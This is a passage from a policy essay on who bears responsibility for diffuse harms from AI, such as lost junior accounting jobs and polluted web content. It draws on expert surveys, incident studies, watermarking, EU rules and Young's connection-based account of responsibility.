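Combining a lab's usage figures with payroll records would require the lab to release the figures, accounting firms to report which software they bought, and a statistics office to match the data. Each can plausibly say that the problem is someone else's.

Iris Marion Young's four guides (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) can help divide the work among labs, deployers, users and governments. In the case of jobs, they apply only if the graduates' hardship is an injustice. The duty to check a page before publishing it doesn't depend on showing an injustice.

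### How 272 experts rated responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. Each rated only risks they knew about. Sixty-six claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment, 71 in false information, and 112 in the pollution of shared information.

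The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the score covers three things: how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk (obligation), how far it has the skills and resources to do so (capability), and how far it contributes to the harm (causal influence).

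Labs received median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received them on most. The experts gave users a moderate score at most. People who don't use AI but are affected by it mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the users the most vulnerable.

A single score can hide why an actor is responsible. Suppose an expert would give a government 5 for obligation, 5 for capability and 2 for causal influence, and a lab 3, 4 and 5 on the same three measures. Both average 4, but the government's score comes mainly from its duty and ability to act, and the lab's from its part in causing the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked experts only for the combined score.

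In written comments, one expert argued that a supplier of automation is not responsible for the jobs its customers cut, just as makers of solar cells do not have to look after coal miners. The expert assigned that duty to the employer, unions or the government. The comparison is a good reason not to blame labs for selling a useful product. But an accounting firm cannot reopen its profession to new workers by itself, and a lab with a million business customers knows things about the change that no single employer does.

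Experts also disagreed about who is most responsible for harms to information. One said deployers, because they choose the ranking, default settings and channels, and earn money from users' attention. Another thought the panel overestimated what labs could prevent just by building models differently, though several large companies both build models and run the products people use. A third compared AI to social media, where individuals share false claims but platforms are the best place to intervene.

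False information was among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe within five years on current trends. For inequality and unemployment, the experts put the chance at 11% even if companies and governments took affordable precautions. A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. As one participant pointed out, a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose that much in a year without work, and this could happen in a future that was good overall.

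The risk categories also fit diffuse harms imperfectly. "False information" means errors that mislead people, and the study defines pollution of the information ecosystem in terms of personalised misinformation and filter bubbles. Neither category covers the gradual loss of variety that Dolezal and colleagues measured.

Only nine of the experts said they worked for a leading AI company, so labs had little input into ratings that assigned them much of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values. The ratings therefore show what informed people expect of each actor but cannot establish that actor's duties.

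### What the public expects and how companies respond

Members of the public seem to expect more of users than the experts do. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States. Each participant read about something going wrong with a fictional AI tool, usually a chatbot. Many wanted users and the public to address the risks, as well as governments and companies. In an earlier American survey by David and colleagues, cited in the paper, people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

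This may be partly because the scenarios described single bad conversations, which lead readers to think about what the user could have done. The researchers left out AI's demand for resources because it rarely shows up in a single conversation, and the same is true of the loss of a traineeship. Participants were also good at recognising errors in a chatbot's answers but often unaware of developers' earlier decisions, such as how to collect data, so they could hardly hold labs responsible for them.

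*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harms involving AI. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses to harms. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Others recorded what victims and lawmakers did, or a comment that a journalist had obtained from the company.

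Large technology companies that had harmed users of their own products generally engaged seriously only if the authorities could pressure them under an existing law. There were responses to seven incidents in which a system harmed users and the same company had built and deployed it. The authorities held the company to account in three of these. In the other four, the company did little more than issue a statement or temporarily switch off a feature.

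Companies seemed to respond better when they had harmed an organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation in a later incident. Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language model, as is the case for the lab behind the accounting firm's software.

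Seven incidents are too few to establish a rule, and the database depends on what English-language journalists choose to report. It also misses most diffuse harms, such as a slow fall in hiring, because they produce no single incident. But if companies seldom engage with harms that have a clear victim and date unless they face legal pressure, they are unlikely to do more about diffuse ones.

### Applying the four guides

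| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | Controls the model, its price and the usage data | Earns money from every use | Wants public trust and clean training data, but sells automation | High, because there are few leading labs, though competition law sets limits |
| Deployer | Controls its own posts and pages | Saves wages or writing time | Will need experienced staff later | Professional and trade associations |
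| User | Very little alone | Saves time | May lose work, and reads the same web as everyone else | Unions and volunteer communities |
| Government | Can bind all the others | Collects some tax from AI | Loses payroll tax, but wants investment | Already organised, but weak across borders |

Most of the work in the table falls to labs and governments, which is also where the experts placed it. Deployers and users still have duties, because a lab cannot decide, for example, whether an accountant reads a report before sending it.

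### Measuring effects and marking text

The cheapest useful thing a lab can do about jobs is to release usage data, broken down by occupation and region, in a form that statisticians can match with payroll records. If this took ten economists at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, a small expense for a leading lab. Protecting customers' privacy and persuading rival labs to count the same things would be harder. Governments could use the data to identify which occupations need help before the shortage of experienced people appears, though the data alone would not create traineeships.

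To protect shared information, a lab can mark the text its models write. At most points in a sentence, several words would work equally well. In a simple version of the method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. Unmarked text uses the favoured words about half the time, so 400 words should contain about 200 of them. The chance of an unmarked text that long containing 240 or more is less than 1 in 20,000.

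Short texts are much harder to identify. With the same leaning, a 25-word product description would contain 15 favoured words, but about one in five unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many. Rewording a text with another model also removes most of the mark, and people who download a model can often switch the marking off.

Marking AI text would still help developers keep it out of their training data, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, and let researchers measure its spread with fewer false alarms. But a rabbit owner could not use a mark to check whether the dose on a page is right, because the dog walker's tidied price list and a page of dangerous advice could carry the same mark.

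### What labs have promised

Google has gone furthest in marking AI-generated text. It built a system called SynthID into its Gemini chatbot and tested it on about 20 million responses. Users rated the marked responses about as highly as the unmarked ones. In 2024 Google released the method for other developers to use.

The images OpenAI's models make carry information about their origin, though a screenshot can remove it. The company wrote in 2024 that it had developed an accurate way to mark text but was still weighing the risks. It said people could get around the marking, which might also stigmatise those who use AI to write in a second language. Marking text could also reduce use of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that in a survey for OpenAI, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not.

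In July 2023, leading labs voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. The promise did not cover text, which is the main concern in the web studies.

On jobs, labs have mostly offered research, training and suggestions for governments. In September 2025 OpenAI pledged to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and announced a platform to match workers with employers. Anthropic started a programme in June 2025 to fund research on AI's economic effects, alongside its index of how people use Claude. That October it published policy ideas for discussion, including taxes on computing or tokens and help for displaced workers. In April 2026 OpenAI published its own list, which included a public wealth fund and trials of a shorter working week.

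These measures are useful, but they are also what a lab would choose if it wanted to help without changing its business. Training people to use AI brings in customers. A target for certificates measures how many people pass a course, not how many find work. A lab that suggests a tax has committed to nothing until it supports a bill. A lab could make a more demanding promise by naming a measurable trigger, such as a given fall in junior hiring in the occupations where its models do the most work, and stating what it would then pay for or change.

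### Europe's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to add machine-detectable marks to the text, images, sound and video their systems generate, as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

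The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a deal EU lawmakers reached in May gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. It now applies to both old and new systems, though it is too early to know how well it works. Because every lab that sells in Europe has to comply, none should lose customers there to a rival that leaves its text unmarked.

Publishers and other deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives publishers a reason to check their pages, which helps readers more than a label does. But advice about sick rabbits may not count as a matter of public interest. If it doesn't, the lab has to mark the text in a way that only software can read,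 and the publisher doesn't have to tell its readers that AI wrote it.

### Planning changes with staff

A deployer has less power than a lab but more direct control over the result. The accounting firm can decide how to use the time that software saves and discuss the decision with the people who do the work. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* recommend that companies work with affected workers on a plan for each risk, starting with the risks that would do the most severe harm. In Germany, employee-elected works councils already have a right to be informed and consulted when an employer plans to introduce AI.

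Consultation takes a few meetings, and it can prevent mistakes, because a senior bookkeeper may know which tasks a beginner needs to do by hand to learn. But it mainly protects people who already work at the firm. If the choice is between dismissing a colleague and leaving two posts unfilled, the staff will probably prefer the second, and the graduates who might have taken those posts are not consulted. Someone has to speak for them, perhaps a college or the professional body's student section.

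The firm could also keep both posts. On the earlier figures, a trainee costs $2,000 a year more than software, so keeping two would add $4,000 a year. The firm can afford that, but a competitor that trains nobody saves the same sum and could use it to hire the two accountants away once they know the work. A scheme in which firms that don't train help pay those that do would remove most of that advantage. Proposing one to the professional body would take little effort and, if it succeeds, could preserve far more than two posts.

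### Is it a mistake to moralise about personal use?

In 2025 fans criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that such criticism draws attention away from companies and governments. They see the same mistake in articles about the energy used by thanking a chatbot, and in ChatGPT's reminder that users should check important information. In their view, users are expected to correct for a design that pushes them the other way. For example, a chatbot that ends each answer by suggesting another question encourages the queries that people are supposed to feel guilty about.

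They are right about most ordinary use, since a single query does so little harm. It is less certain that blaming users protects companies and governments. Maitra and colleagues rely on research into public debate about climate change, which suggests that personal and political accounts of responsibility displace each other because attention is limited. They cite no similar research on AI. Many of the Americans in the 2026 survey called on companies, governments and users at once, which is slight evidence against the claim. But survey respondents can easily name everyone, whereas a legislature has time for only a few bills.

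One reply is that users can do more together than alone. In June 2023, volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, went on strike after the company told them to stop removing most answers they suspected AI had written. They returned in August after the company agreed to new rules. The same year, Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days. The agreement they reached prevents studios from forcing writers to use AI.

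Maitra and colleagues would not object to any of this, since they value collective restraint and accept that individuals can be at fault, as when a lawyer cites cases that a chatbot invented. The remaining disagreement is about tone. People often join a strike or a campaign because someone has persuaded them that it matters morally, so a movement that never appealed to conscience would have trouble recruiting. The useful appeal is to ask people to help change the rule, since shaming a stranger over one query recruits nobody.

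Users also have a few duties that don't depend on what others do. An accountant who sends a client a report should read it first, because a particular person will rely on it. That may take ten minutes, and it helps protect the client even if every other accountant is careless.

### Making rules that bind everyone

Only a government can compel unwilling firms to contribute. It can also collect information that nobody will volunteer. In 2025 New York State added a question to the form that companies file before large layoffs, asking whether automation was a reason. For most of the first year, no company said yes. Firms have little to gain from admitting it, and the form doesn't cover jobs they never filled. A statistics office would learn more by asking a sample of firms what AI they bought and how many entry-level workers they hired, then matching the answers with tax records.

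Such a survey is cheap. Retraining, better social insurance and lower taxes on junior wages cost more, but they are the most likely to help graduates who have already missed out. For harms to information, large search engines are the best target, because a regulator can check their results without inspecting millions of small sites.

Governments have mixed motives because they want AI companies to invest in their countries. That makes them less reliable than their score in the Delphi study might suggest. They have the power to act, but voters, unions and professional bodies may have to push them to use it.

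### Three cases

In each of these cases, the blame-based view and Young's connection-based view give different answers.

| Case | Blame-based view | Connection-based view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firm stops hiring juniors | It owes nothing | It should help to change the process, but need not fill the posts |
| A publisher generates 1,000 pages unchecked | It is to blame for careless errors that hurt readers | It should also stop crowding out better pages, and support common standards |
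| A lab halves its prices | It owes nothing, unless it is trying to destroy competitors | It owes more than the firm does, but need not keep prices high |

Nobody can blame the firm for its purchase, but if the graduates' hardship is unjust, on Young's view the firm shares responsibility for reform. It might meet that responsibility by reporting its hiring figures and arguing for a training scheme.

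Suppose the publisher's 1,000 pages are about sick rabbits, and ten of them give a wrong dose. A blame-based view works well for those ten, because the publisher could have found the errors and is clearly the one who published them, even if a court would award no compensation. The view is harder to apply to the other 990. On the earlier figures, the 1,000 pages waste an expected 50 hours of readers' time but have a 90% chance of pushing no good guide off the first page of search results.

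Young's view, like Kagan's calculation, applies to those pages too, but that doesn't mean the publisher must check all 1,000. It should publish no more than it can afford to check. Checking them all at $20 a page would cost $20,000, while 50 hours of readers' time is worth $1,000 at $20 an hour. Rabbit owners could probably learn nearly as much from 50 well-chosen pages, which would cost $1,000 to check.

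The two views differ most in the lab's case. If the lab halves its price and the supplier of the accounting software passes on its $1,000 annual saving on tokens, the software's price falls from $48,000 to $47,000. Our firm had already switched, so its choice doesn't change. But if 100,000 firms each have one post to fill, and the cost of a trainee is spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000, the share of firms that find software cheaper rises from 60% to 65%. The lab's one decision therefore removes 5,000 more posts.

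Nobody would normally blame a company for cutting its prices, so on the blame-based view, a decision that leads to the loss of 5,000 posts is no different from one that leads to the loss of two. On Young's view, the lab's power and profit give it a much larger share of the duty, and it can't claim that its contribution is too small to notice. It might argue that a rival would soon have cut prices anyway. If the rival would have done so a month later, the lab only brought the loss forward by a month, but the rival could make the same argument about the lab.

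The price cut may also create work. A job impact tool, Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, includes questions about whether lower costs will reach customers and whether they will then buy enough extra to keep people employed. If software cuts the labour in a set of accounts from ten hours to eight, clients would have to buy 25% more accounts to keep total hours the same. Most businesses need only one set a year, so they are unlikely to do so. They may spend their savings on other things and create jobs elsewhere, but not necessarily for accounting graduates.

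A lab that kept its prices high would withhold those benefits and make the tool more expensive for hospitals and schools. Before a large price cut, it could do its share better by estimating which occupations will be affected, telling the professional bodies and the government, and contributing to retraining. Early notice would give the graduates the time they need to adjust.

### When others neglect their share

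Suppose ten accounting firms agree to take two trainees each, at an extra cost of $4,000 per firm, and eight then back out. The other two could save all 20 posts only by taking ten trainees each, at a cost of $20,000 per firm. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to give up more than they would if everyone did their part, so the two firms still owe only two posts each. Zofia Stemplowska disagrees and thinks people must sometimes also do the share that others have left undone. If two adults see two children drowning and one adult walks away, the other should surely save both if that is easy.

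Murphy's limit seems reasonable for the traineeships because, unlike in the drowning case, the burden on the two firms is much heavier and the government can help in other ways. But the two firms should still object publicly, and the professional body should press the other eight to explain themselves. Those eight are now to blame because they accepted a fair share of the work and then abandoned it. An actor that never agreed to anything is harder to blame, because Young leaves people free to choose how they contribute. But a lab that spent ten years releasing no data, joining no scheme and opposing every rule could no longer use that freedom as a defence.

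Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it. One protection is to give each task a named owner and a date. A statement like "The industry should monitor junior hiring" is easy to neglect, but with "The statistics office will publish junior hiring by occupation every March, using data that these five labs supply in January", anyone can see who failed to do their part.

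No plausible duty requires a firm to hold back alone if that would close it without saving the profession. In the Layoff Trap example, a firm with 100 jobs that held back while the other four automated ended up 3.9 wages worse off than if it had copied them. A firm with thin margins might close after such a loss, and its existing staff would lose their jobs. The firm can still take steps that cost little, such as consulting its staff, and steps that work even if its rivals do nothing. The publisher, for example, cannot excuse wrong doses by pointing out that other sites also publish them.

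For expensive steps, a firm can make a conditional promise, such as taking two trainees if at least half of the association's members do the same. The firm isn't bound if too few agree, and each new promise makes the next firm's decision easier. Labs could make similar promises about common measurements.

Competition is the labs' best excuse for not acting alone, and it has some merit. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that labs and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. But a lab that truly can't act alone should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, and it loses the excuse if it lobbies against that rule.
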